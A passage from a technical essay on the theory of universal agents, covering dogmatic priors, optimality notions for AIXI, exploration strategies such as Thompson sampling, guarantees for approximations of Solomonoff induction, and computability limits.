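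Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third right, which is worse than guessing at random. In a choice between slot machines, AIXI can stay forever with any machine whose average payout is above zero.

The same change of prior does very little harm to prediction. Every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its original weight, so the bound on total log loss rises by log 200, or about 7.6 bits over all time. Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for AIXI's rewards. With a badly chosen universal machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum on the original intelligence measure. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a universal prior under which that policy scores close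 to the maximum.

These priors put almost all their weight on one particular threat, about 99 percent when ε is 0.01. A more balanced prior would give similar weight to an environment where the same deviation earns a reward of 1 forever. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind these priors should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes them. One proposal is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a reference machine. But for ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can simulate the original with only about 7 extra bits, and the translation in the other direction is also short if π and the original machine are simple. The proposal also doesn't specify which reference machine to use.

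### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion seems attractive because it does not depend on weighing environments against each other. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Their proof starts with any policy π and assumes that another policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some finite history. One environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes and reward 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

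This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. A policy that always does nothing is therefore also Pareto optimal. An approximation to AIXI would automatically be Pareto optimal too, so this property tells us nothing about whether the approximation acts well.

### Self-optimization

A more useful requirement is that the agent's value approach the best possible value as it learns. A policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments if it meets this requirement in every environment in the class, along every infinite history. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too.

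The theorem applies, for example, to ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes. In these environments the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. Leike explains that the agent's effective horizon must also keep growing. This horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the agent's discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, for example, about 460 steps contain 99 percent of it. If the horizon keeps growing, the agent could explore the whole environment from scratch at any time and give up only a vanishing share of its future reward. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can trap a Bayesian agent even in these environments.

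No policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments, so the theorem does not help AIXI there.

### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality requires convergence only along the histories that the agent itself produces. The gap at step t is the difference between the best possible value from that point on and the value of the agent's policy:

$$\Delta_t=V^*_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$$

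There are several versions, which differ in the mistakes they allow. Each has to hold in every environment in the class.

| Version | Requirement | Large mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap goes to 0 with probability 1 | Finitely many |
| In mean | The expected gap goes to 0 | Infinitely many, if their probability goes to 0 |
| Weak | The average gap over time goes to 0 with probability 1 | Infinitely many, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |

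Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in that class, whatever its prior.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ in which the agent can exploit or explore. Exploiting gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring starts a detour without reward, and a detour that starts at step t is long enough to cover all but a fraction 1/t of the discount weight on future rewards. If the agent explored infinitely often, its true value would be at most 1/t each time, so by on-policy convergence its own estimate of that value would also approach zero. But the posterior weight of μ is at least w(μ), and exploiting forever in μ has value 1/2, so the agent always has a policy that it values at w(μ)/2 or more. It must therefore stop exploring after some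 step t₀.

A second environment is identical to the first up to t₀, but exploring after t₀ leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same history as before and keeps exploiting. Its gap is 1/2 at every step from then on, so it fails all three versions in the table. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent concludes that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile. The second environment is computable and has positive prior weight, so realizability does not prevent the failure.

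### Limits on deterministic policies

Non-Bayesian agents also face limits. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments if the discount function is computable.

In Lattimore and Hutter's proof, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy can go down occasionally, but from some step T onward it never does so for long enough to lose a quarter of its discounted future reward. With γ = 0.99, this rules out 29 downs in a row. They then construct an environment that is the same except that, after T, every further "down" following such a run gives a reward of 1. The policy never makes the run, so it never gets more than 1/2 per step. Always going down would be worth at least 3/4.

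Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes, so the policy always gets 0 when it could have got 1. They note that this environment is about as complex as the policy itself, so they consider it a serious problem mainly in an adversarial world or one that contains other learning agents.

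Leike stresses that the result on strong optimality applies only to deterministic policies. In the up-and-down example, a policy could go down at step t with probability 1/log t. This probability and the expected loss from exploring both go to zero, but the probability falls so slowly that runs of 29 downs still occur infinitely often with probability 1, so the policy eventually unlocks the reward.

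*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomized agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

### Adding exploration

Lattimore and Hutter's own remedy is to explore in bursts. Their agent lists all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At step k, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts log k steps. They proved that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with geometric discounting, where rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step.

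The bursts have to keep getting longer because an important discovery may require a long sequence of unrewarded actions. With natural logarithms, the agent spends only about 95 of its first million steps exploring, but it can't have a burst as long as the 460-step horizon from the earlier example until about 10^200 steps have passed. A guarantee about the limit can therefore hold for an agent that learns nothing useful in any realistic amount of time.

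BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores more deliberately. It calculates how much information the best exploration plan is expected to yield within its horizon. If this exceeds a threshold that falls over time, the agent follows that plan for a full horizon. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

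Another approach is to make the agent optimistic, so that it acts on a favorable hypothesis until the data rule it out. Such an agent would take the untried action immediately. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter proved that optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal in finite and compact classes of environments.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proved that it is asymptotically optimal in mean, for any countable class of environments that contains the true one:

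$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi_T}_{\mu}(h_t)\bigr]\;\to\;0$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampling policy. Equivalently, for any ε > 0, the probability that the agent's value is more than ε below the optimal value goes to zero. Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In Leike's counterexample, the agent draws false hypotheses infinitely often and each time commits to a detour that loses reward. Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal.

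Leike explains informally why it works by dividing the possible draws into three groups. In the first, the best policy for the drawn environment is also good in the true environment. In the second, the predicted rewards are too high, and the agent finds this out when it follows the policy and gets less. In the third, the predicted rewards are too low, and following the policy may not reveal the error. But the agent will sometimes draw an environment from the first group instead, and the rewards it then gets are evidence against the environments in the third group.

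This exploration can lose a lot of reward. In an example adapted from Leike, an agent has 1,000 steps to play 1,001 slot machines. The first machine pays 0.999, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay 0. A Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns a total of 1 less than it would have by always playing the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 less.

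### Worlds with traps

In the first example of this section, Thompson sampling draws the favorable environment with probability 0.1 each time, so after ten draws on average it takes the irreversible action. The long-run rewards per step are then:

| Agent | Favorable environment is true | Unfavorable environment is true | Average, weighted by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
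| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in both environments, even though it ends up with no reward in one of them. Once it is in the trap, no policy can get any reward, so the best possible value is 0 and the agent's value matches it. The Bayes-optimal agent does far better on average under the prior, but it is not asymptotically optimal in the favorable environment. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their definitions count an agent as optimal after it has entered a trap it cannot leave. They consider this unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments that do not allow recovery.

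Regret does count such losses. Here it means the difference in expected total undiscounted reward between the best policy for the true environment and the agent. The goal is sublinear regret, which makes the average loss per step go to zero. No agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Any rule for choosing the first action has a regret of at least m/2 after m steps in one of the two arrangements.

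Leike therefore adds an assumption called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if following the worst possible policy up to step t, instead of the optimal one, lowers the best value the agent can still expect by an amount that goes to zero as t grows. Under this assumption, and conditions on the discount function that Leike describes as minor, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. The unfavorable environment in the example is not recoverable, because one bad action permanently reduces the best achievable reward from 0.5 to 0.

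Leike and Hutter use traps to question whether asymptotic optimality is a good goal. They note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Other asymptotically optimal agents have the same problem, because an agent that permanently avoids an option will fail in an environment where that option is the best. A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid options that look dangerous, but it depends on its prior to identify them correctly. Without outside assurance that mistakes are recoverable, I see no reason to prefer asymptotic optimality to Bayes-optimality with a carefully chosen prior.

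### Which guarantees are left to approximate

An approximation to AIXI could still try to keep two guarantees in the class of all computable environments. The first is on-policy accuracy, which means that the agent learns to predict the results of its own actions. The second is ε-optimality under the mixture, which means that the agent's expected reward, calculated with AIXI's own prior, is within ε of AIXI's.

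The choice of universal machine has little effect on on-policy accuracy, but it heavily affects how useful ε-optimality is. With a dogmatic prior, a better approximation would only match the policy that the prior favors more closely. Asymptotic optimality is not on the list because AIXI does not have it. In Orseau's second environment, an algorithm that explored more than AIXI would eventually earn twice as much reward per step as AIXI does.

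## Which kinds of approximation preserve the guarantees?

A predictor ρ can be close to the ideal mixture ξ in several senses, and some preserve much more of ξ's performance than others. The table lists five, where n is the number of symbols so far and w is the prior weight of the true environment μ.

| Sense of "ρ approximates ξ" | Condition | Extra log loss in environment μ |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence in the limit | A sequence of predictors approaches ξ(x) for every history x | No bound for any one predictor in the sequence |
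| Dominance | ρ(x) ≥ c·ξ(x) for every history x | At most log 1/c |
| Closeness on every prediction | Each predicted probability is at least 1 − α times ξ's | At most n log 1/(1 − α) |
| Small average divergence | D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η | Can be of order η/w |
| Near-equal value | Expected rewards under ρ and ξ differ by at most ε | No bound |

### Convergence in the limit

An algorithm can approach the universal prior M(x) from below by running every program for k steps, adding up the weights of those that print x, and repeating with a larger k. But no program can print more than k symbols in k steps, so the sum is zero for every history longer than k. A predictor that used a fixed k would have infinite log loss by symbol k + 1. The algorithm could increase k as the history grows, but convergence alone doesn't determine how fast k should grow. Computability theory determines which parts of Solomonoff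 induction and AIXI an algorithm can approximate even in this weak sense.

### Dominance

Suppose that ρ gives every history at least a fixed fraction c of the probability that ξ gives it. Combining this with ξ's own dominance over μ gives

$$\rho(x)\;\ge\;c\,\xi(x)\;\ge\;c\,w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

$$-\log\rho(x)\;\le\;-\log\mu(x)+\log\frac{1}{w(\mu)}+\log\frac{1}{c}$$

The approximation therefore adds at most log 1/c bits, on every sequence and in every environment. If c = 1/1000, that is about 10 bits in total over all time. The bounds on squared error and wrong guesses, as well as the merging of opinions, all depend on dominance, so they also hold for ρ, with log 1/c added to the prior term in the bounds.

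The guarantees also hold if ρ dominates each environment directly, even if it doesn't stay within a constant factor of ξ. Leike's example is an ideal data compressor, which finds the length Km(x) of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The predictor that gives x the probability 2^−Km(x) differs from M by more than a constant factor, but it dominates every computable environment, so its predictions still merge with those of the true environment.

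The fraction may also shrink as the history grows. If ρ(x) is at least ξ(x)/f(n), the extra loss after n symbols is at most log f(n). For f(n) = n², that is about 40 bits after a million symbols. The average extra loss per symbol still goes to zero, but individual predictions may never converge. In an example adapted from Leike, the true sequence is all ones, and ρ predicts each 1 with probability 1, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where the probability is 1/2. It loses 20 bits over the first million symbols, but it never stops making errors of 1/2. Leike shows that an agent with such a predictor and a bounded horizon estimates the value of its own policy correctly on average over time, provided f grows more slowly than exponentially.

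Dominance does not guarantee that an agent will act well. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior dominates the original mixture and predicts almost as well, but an agent that plans with it may do nothing forever.

### Closeness on every prediction

It may seem safer to require that ρ be accurate at every step. But small relative errors multiply over a long history. If each predicted probability is at least 1 − α times ξ's, then

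$$\rho(x)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)^n\,\xi(x)$$

With α = 0.001, the extra log loss can reach 1,443 bits after a million symbols, and it keeps growing. For the total to stay bounded, α has to shrink over time. For example, if α is 1/(t+1)² at step t, the factors 1 − α multiply to 1/2 over an infinite sequence, so the total extra loss is at most 1 bit.

The errors have to be small relative to ξ's probabilities, not just in absolute terms. A predictor within 0.001 of ξ on every symbol could give probability zero to a symbol that ξ gives 0.0005. If that symbol occurs, the total log loss is infinite, however accurate the later predictions are.

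Dominance also does not guarantee that ρ is close to ξ on every prediction. With c = 1/1000, ρ could assign probability 1/2 to each outcome for nine of ξ's most confident predictions and still dominate ξ. Each such change at most halves the probability of the history, so nine of them reduce it by a factor of at most 2^9 = 512.

### Small average divergence

Machine learning usually provides a weaker kind of closeness. Suppose a training process draws an environment from the prior, generates a sequence from it and scores the predictor ρ by its log loss. ξ has the lowest possible expected loss, and ρ's expected loss exceeds it by exactly D(ξ‖ρ), the KL divergence of ρ from ξ. A predictor trained to within η bits of this minimum therefore satisfies D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. Researchers have trained neural networks on this principle.

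Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a preprint from October 2026, worked out which guarantees such a predictor keeps. They say that AI tools developed and drafted all the proofs, which they then checked and revised. For every environment μ in the class, with prior weight w, they prove that ρ's total expected log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows μ by at most about

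$$1.58\left(\log\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

bits, however long the sequence runs. The extra loss therefore stays finite in every environment. But the approximation error η is now divided by the prior weight. Only a fraction w(μ) of the training sequences come from μ, so an extra loss of η/w(μ) on those sequences raises the average training loss by only η.

Suppose η is 0.001 bits and the environment has a complexity of 30 bits, so its weight w is about 2^−30. The ideal mixture loses at most about 30 bits. For the approximation, the term η/w is 0.001 × 2^30, or about 1.07 million bits.

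#### Errors after a rare prefix

Li and Teng show that a penalty of this size can occur. In their construction, the environment prints a fixed string y and then zeros forever. Suppose ξ gives y a probability of 2^−30. The predictor ρ copies ξ, except that after y it treats the next 1,073,741 symbols as coin flips for as long as the zeros continue.

Replacing a binary prediction with a coin flip adds at most 1 bit of divergence, and a sequence drawn from ξ begins with y with probability 2^−30, so all the changes together add at most 1,073,741 × 2^−30 bits to the average divergence, which is just under 0.001. But in the chosen environment every sequence begins with y, so ρ loses one bit on each of more than a million zeros that ξ soon learns to predict almost perfectly. Each coin flip also adds 1/2 to the total squared error, or about 537,000 in all.

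The penalty reaches η/w only if the mixture gives y not much more probability than the weight of this one environment. Otherwise y would be common in training, and errors after it would count for more in training. Li and Teng therefore choose strings made of m ones, a zero and then m further bits, such that no program shorter than m bits prints the whole string. The leading ones mark where the string ends, so no string of this form is the beginning of another. The coding theorem then limits ξ(y) to a constant times 2^−K(y), which is about the weight of the environment. The construction works for infinitely many computable environments, with constants that depend only on the universal machine. The figures above ignore these constants.

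The predictor ρ is contrived, and Li and Teng's theorem does not show that real training produces anything like it. But the training loss does little to prevent such errors, since a mistake on one sequence in a billion barely changes the average.

Requiring predictors to be computable does not remove the penalty either. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) shows that for any one of these environments and a finite horizon, the bad predictor can be a finite table of rational numbers. Suwandi concludes that only a stronger restriction could remove the penalty, such as a limit on resources or on the learning procedure. A time limit alone seems unlikely to be enough, because the altered predictor ρ only has to check whether the history is y followed by zeros. If ξ is efficient to compute for some class of environments, so is ρ.

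#### Average performance

By contrast, Li and Teng prove that, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the expected squared error of ρ exceeds that of ξ by at most (ln 2)η. With η = 0.001, this is less than 0.0007.

The proof uses the fact that ξ's prediction is the posterior-weighted mean of the candidates' predictions. For any set of numbers, the average squared distance to a value r is the variance of the numbers plus the squared distance between r and their mean. Let A(ρ) be ρ's expected total squared error over n symbols, averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Applying the rule at each history and adding up gives an exact equation:

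$$A(\rho)=A(\xi)+\Delta(\xi,\rho)$$

Here Δ(ξ, ρ) is the expected total squared difference between the two predictors' probabilities when the data come from ξ. Δ(ξ, ρ) is at most (ln 2)η. In the rare-prefix example, the squared error of 537,000 occurs in an environment with weight 2^−30, so it adds only 0.0005 to the average.

The same equation implies that the environments in which ρ's predictions differ from ξ's by a total squared error of 1 or more have a combined prior weight of at most 0.0007. But under the universal prior, almost any environment with a program longer than about 10 bits has less weight than that by itself. The average guarantee therefore does very little to rule out errors this large in any particular environment of interest.

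The result also depends on the error measure. It holds exactly for KL divergence, where the average excess is at most η. Li and Teng show that it fails for squared Hellinger error, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. In their counterexample, the sequence is all ones with prior weight 3/4 and all zeros with weight 1/4. The mixture gives a first 1 the probability 3/4, but a prediction of 9/10 would minimize the average Hellinger error. Lowering the prediction from 3/4 by a small amount u therefore raises that average error in proportion to u, while the divergence grows only in proportion to u², so no fixed multiple of the divergence bounds the increase for small u.

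Li and Teng suggest that the gap between the two results helps explain why large language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, and badly on some rare tasks. This is plausible, but it assumes that such a model has a small divergence from a suitable mixture. Suwandi points out that neither low training loss nor good predictions on unrelated text establishes this.

#### A different test prior

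In practice, the environments where people use a predictor may have a different distribution from those in training. Suppose the new prior gives each environment at most C times its training weight. Li and Teng compare ρ with the ideal mixture for the new prior, and show that ρ's average squared error is larger by at most

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

With η = 0.001, this gives the following limits:

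| C | Example of a test distribution | Limit on the extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as in training | 0.0007 |
| 100 | A family of environments with 1% of the training weight | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | A family with a millionth of the training weight | 900 |
| 2^30 | One environment with a weight of 2^−30 | 750,000 |

The log C term is the usual result of starting with the wrong prior, and it remains even if ρ equals ξ. The Cη term comes from the approximation. It is negligible in the second row and makes up almost all of the limit in the last row.

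The choice of universal machine therefore matters more for an approximation than for exact Solomonoff induction. In the exact case, switching between two machines whose program lengths differ by at most b bits adds only about b bits of loss. But the prior weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^b, and this factor multiplies η. With η = 0.001, 4^b·η is about 1,000 for b = 10 and about a billion for b = 20. An approximation trained on one machine's prior may therefore have no useful guarantee under another's.

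Li and Teng also derive remedies, the simplest of which is to train more often on the environments that matter. Raising an environment's weight in the training mixture from 2^−30 to 1% lowers the limit on its squared error from 750,000 to 5.8. This assumes that training reaches the same η on the new mixture and that someone knows in advance which environments matter. If the training data have category labels, a designer can also control the divergence within each category separately, for example by minimizing the largest divergence.

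Another remedy is to train on the expected p-th power of the log loss instead of the expected log loss, which penalizes rare large losses more heavily. The approximation term then becomes (η/w)^(1/p), where η is now the excess in the new objective, and the bound gains a term that grows as log n. With p = 2 and the earlier numbers, the approximation term falls from about a million to about 1,000, but reaching the same η may be harder under this objective.

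#### Finite data

All these results take D(ξ‖ρ) as given, but a real learner only sees a finite sample. Li and Teng consider a learner that receives m independent training sequences of length n and picks a predictor with nearly the lowest log loss on them. More data does not remove the divergence of the best predictor available to the learner, or the error from not minimizing the training loss exactly. The probability that D(ξ‖ρ) exceeds the sum of these two errors by more than any fixed margin falls exponentially with m.

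The expected divergence can nevertheless be infinite for every m. Suppose the data are single tosses of a fair coin, and the learner can choose between "always tails" and "heads with probability 1/4". All m training tosses are tails with probability 2^−m, in which case the learner picks "always tails", which has infinite divergence from the truth. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring squared error, which is always finite over n symbols. The expected average excess is then at most the two errors plus a term that falls exponentially with m.

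The exponential rate depends on the probability of the least likely training sequence, which limits its usefulness. There are 2^100 binary sequences of length 100, and the universal mixture gives all of them positive probability, so the least likely has a probability of at most 2^−100. The proof squares this probability, so it guarantees nothing without more than 2^199 training sequences. The result also covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences.

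### From predictions to decisions

Errors in an agent's model matter if they change which policy the agent chooses. A model and a policy together define a probability distribution over whole histories. The total variation distance between two such distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Leike shows that if total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values under two models differ by at most this distance.

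Let π* be the best policy under ξ, and let π̂ be the policy that the agent chooses because it is best under ρ. The value that the agent loses is

$$V_{\xi}^{\pi^*}-V_{\xi}^{\hat\pi}=\bigl(V_{\xi}^{\pi^*}-V_{\rho}^{\pi^*}\bigr)+\bigl(V_{\rho}^{\pi^*}-V_{\rho}^{\hat\pi}\bigr)+\bigl(V_{\rho}^{\hat\pi}-V_{\xi}^{\hat\pi}\bigr)$$

If the two models are within total variation ε under both policies, the first and last brackets are at most ε each. The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy under ρ. The loss is therefore at most 2ε. If the agent plans only approximately, and its policy's value is within ζ of the best under ρ, the loss is at most 2ε + ζ.

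This preserves ε-optimality under the mixture ξ, but the loss is averaged over the prior. A loss of 0.02 could be a total loss in one environment with prior weight 0.02 and no loss anywhere else. As with prediction, the guarantee is weak for environments with low prior weight.

A small divergence can satisfy the total variation condition. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(0.35D), where D is the divergence in bits, so a divergence of 0.001 bits gives ε = 0.019 and a loss of at most 0.037. But the divergence has to be small on the histories that π* and π̂ produce, and in training it is measured on the histories of the policy that collected the data.

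#### How planning finds the model's errors

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, each of which ends in a reward of 0 or 1. Its model correctly predicts that 999 of them have a 50 percent chance of success, but it gives the last plan a 90 percent chance when the true chance is 10 percent.

If the training data come from plans chosen at random, the model looks accurate. Its divergence on the bad plan is 2.5 bits, but that plan occurs in only one episode in a thousand, so the average divergence is 0.0025 bits. The total variation distance under random plans is 0.0008. The agent then picks the bad plan because the model wrongly gives it the highest predicted value, and it gets 0.1 on average instead of 0.5. Under this policy, the total variation distance is 0.8, so the 2ε bound gives no useful limit.

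Suwandi measures this problem with a coverage coefficient κ. It is the largest factor by which a policy makes any combination of history and next action more probable than it was in training. If D(ξ‖ρ) is at most η under the training policy, it is at most κη under the new one. When κ is the limit for both π* and π̂, the loss of value is at most

$$\sqrt{2\ln 2\;\kappa\,\eta}$$

With η = 0.001, the bound is 0.037 for κ = 1 and 0.37 for κ = 100. For κ = 1,000 it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. If a policy enters a branch that training never visited, κ is infinite.

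A single unvisited branch matters less if the agent rarely enters it, so Suwandi also proves a version that allows for some failures of coverage. For any c of at least 1, a policy's values under ξ and ρ differ by at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

where δ is the probability, under ξ, that the policy reaches a situation more than c times as probable as in training. With δ = 0.01, c = 10 and η = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.07. But calculating δ requires knowing ξ, and Suwandi does not claim that one can estimate it from an arbitrary dataset.

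The square root is unavoidable when two options are nearly equal. Suppose a safe action succeeds half the time and a risky one 49 percent of the time, but the model predicts 51 percent for the risky one. If the training data contains both actions equally often, η is only about 0.0006 bits, yet the agent takes the risky action and loses 0.01 in success probability. If the true rate is instead 49.5 percent and the prediction 50.5 percent, the loss halves but η falls by a factor of four.

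#### Rare environments and rare actions

Rare actions can increase the penalty for rare environments. Suppose an environment supplies one training episode in 1,000, and the training policy takes a certain action in one episode in 100. A history that identifies the environment and includes the action then occurs in one training episode in 100,000. An agent in that environment that always takes the action will see such a history in every episode, so the upper bound on its prediction error grows by a factor of 100,000.

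The two factors do not always multiply. If nothing in the history has helped identify the environment, all the training episodes with that action are relevant, whichever environment they came from, so only the factor of 100 applies. But Suwandi extends the rare-prefix construction to agents and shows that, for infinitely many computable environments, the extra squared error can be of order κη·2^K(μ). With K(μ) = 30 bits, κ = 100 and η = 0.001, this is about 100 million.

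#### Learning from the agent's own actions

An agent can reduce this problem by collecting new data with its own policy and retraining. In the example with 1,000 plans, it would soon discover that the plan it chose rarely succeeds. If the model overrated 100 plans in the same way, the agent might have to try all 100 before settling on one that the model predicts correctly. Even one failed trial may be unacceptable if its effects are irreversible.

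New data of this kind also do not correct the opposite error, in which the model underrates a plan. The agent never chooses that plan, as with the untried action in the earlier example, so the model can have zero divergence on all the data the agent collects and still be wrong about the best option.

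## How close can any algorithm come to Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

No algorithm can match Solomonoff induction on every computable sequence, because every computable predictor keeps failing forever on some computable sequence. Algorithms can still approach the ideal in weaker ways. One kind produces guesses that eventually settle on the right probabilities, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Another kind covers all environments up to a limit on program length and running time, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length.

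### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by formal rules how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam argued that an adequate method should be computable and should eventually detect any computable pattern, and he proved that no such formal rule can meet both conditions. Sterkenburg (2018) concludes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Solomonoff induction does not offer a way around this proof.

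Given any computable predictor, the proof builds a binary sequence one symbol at a time. If the predictor assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the next symbol being 1, that symbol is 0. Otherwise, it is 1. The predictor therefore never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the symbol that occurs, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. The sequence is computable because this procedure computes it.

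Laplace's rule, for example, gives a 1 the probability (ones + 1)/(symbols + 2). This starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the next symbol is 1. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so the next symbol is 0 again. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule therefore alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Adding the alternating sequence to the predictor's hypotheses would fix this failure, but the enlarged predictor would fail on a different sequence.

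A computable predictor gives the first n symbols of its bad sequence a probability of at most 2^−n, so it cannot dominate the environment that produces them. Therefore, no computable predictor's class contains every computable environment. A predictor whose program is 10,000 bits long loses at least a million bits on the first million symbols of its bad sequence. Solomonoff induction loses little more than 10,000 bits on the whole sequence, because a program that generates it is only slightly longer than the predictor's program. Solomonoff induction has no computable bad sequence because no algorithm can compute its predictions, and so no algorithm can always choose the symbol to which it gives the lower probability.

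Carnap questioned whether a method needs to detect every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law that objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and he would consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam thought scientists could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so a formal account of their methods had to allow for it.

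Putnam also thought his proof did not apply to a method scientists use, which is to accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually adopt it and keep it. But Sterkenburg points out that the method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. No algorithm can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing defective ones that stop making predictions, so a complete supply would be uncomputable. A Bayesian predictor with access to the same supply would also succeed.

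### How complex a predictor has to be

Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that powerful predictors have to be highly complex. This rules out even the more modest goal of a simple algorithm that learns all simple sequences, where a predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. For any predictor, a program that runs the predictor and reverses each guess produces a sequence that the predictor cannot learn. The program needs only a fixed amount of code beyond the predictor's, so the sequence's complexity is at most a constant c above the predictor's own. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n − c.

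Predictors of about this complexity exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. To predict symbol k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then copies symbol k + 1 from the first of these h programs, in a fixed order, that matches the data so far. Programs that stop printing or contradict the data eventually drop out, so the predictor makes only finitely many errors. Storing h takes about n + 1 bits. But no algorithm can compute h for every n, so knowing that the predictor exists does not help to build it.

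Legg also found that beyond a moderate complexity, the analysis of such predictors is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose that a proof system and a program that searches through its proofs together take 10,000 bits to describe. If the system could prove that some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to a million bits, the program could find the proof and print the predictor. The predictor's complexity would be little more than 10,000 bits, far less than such a predictor needs. So if the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove this about any predictor.

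These limits apply to predictors that must succeed on every sequence in a class, including sequences that contain a copy of the predictor. Legg notes that fairly simple compression methods, such as the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, can learn some complex sequences but not others. A short algorithm may therefore do well on the sequences that someone cares about, but it cannot learn all sequences more complex than itself.

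### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks how far uncomputable quantities are from being computable by counting the alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions needed to define them. A program halts if *there is* a step at which it stops. It prints forever if *for every* number n *there is* a step at which it has printed n symbols, so this property is one level higher.

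Halting is limit computable, which means an algorithm can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer for every program. The algorithm guesses that the program never stops, runs it, and changes the guess if the program stops, so the guess changes at most once. Whether a program prints forever is not limit computable.

For numerical quantities such as probabilities, there are four cases:

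- A quantity is computable if an algorithm can calculate it to any requested accuracy.
- It is computable from below if an algorithm can produce guesses that only rise and approach the true value, with no known bound on the remaining error.
- It is limit computable if the guesses approach the true value but may move up and down on the way.
- Above that level, no sequence of computed guesses converges to the right value in every case.

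Leike and Hutter placed versions of Solomonoff's prior in this hierarchy, and did the same for AIXI in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).

| Object | Place in the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Probability that the universal prior M gives a history | Computable from below, but not computable |
| M's prediction of the next symbol | Limit computable, but not computable from below or above |
| Best policy in a known computable environment | Limit computable, and computable if ε-optimal is enough |
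| Exact AIXI with a finite horizon | Not computable, and at most one level above limit computable |
| Exact AIXI with an infinite horizon, as first defined | Not limit computable for some universal machines |
| ε-optimal AIXI with a finite horizon | Limit computable |
| ε-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon and a revised definition of value | Limit computable |

#### Predictions are harder than probabilities

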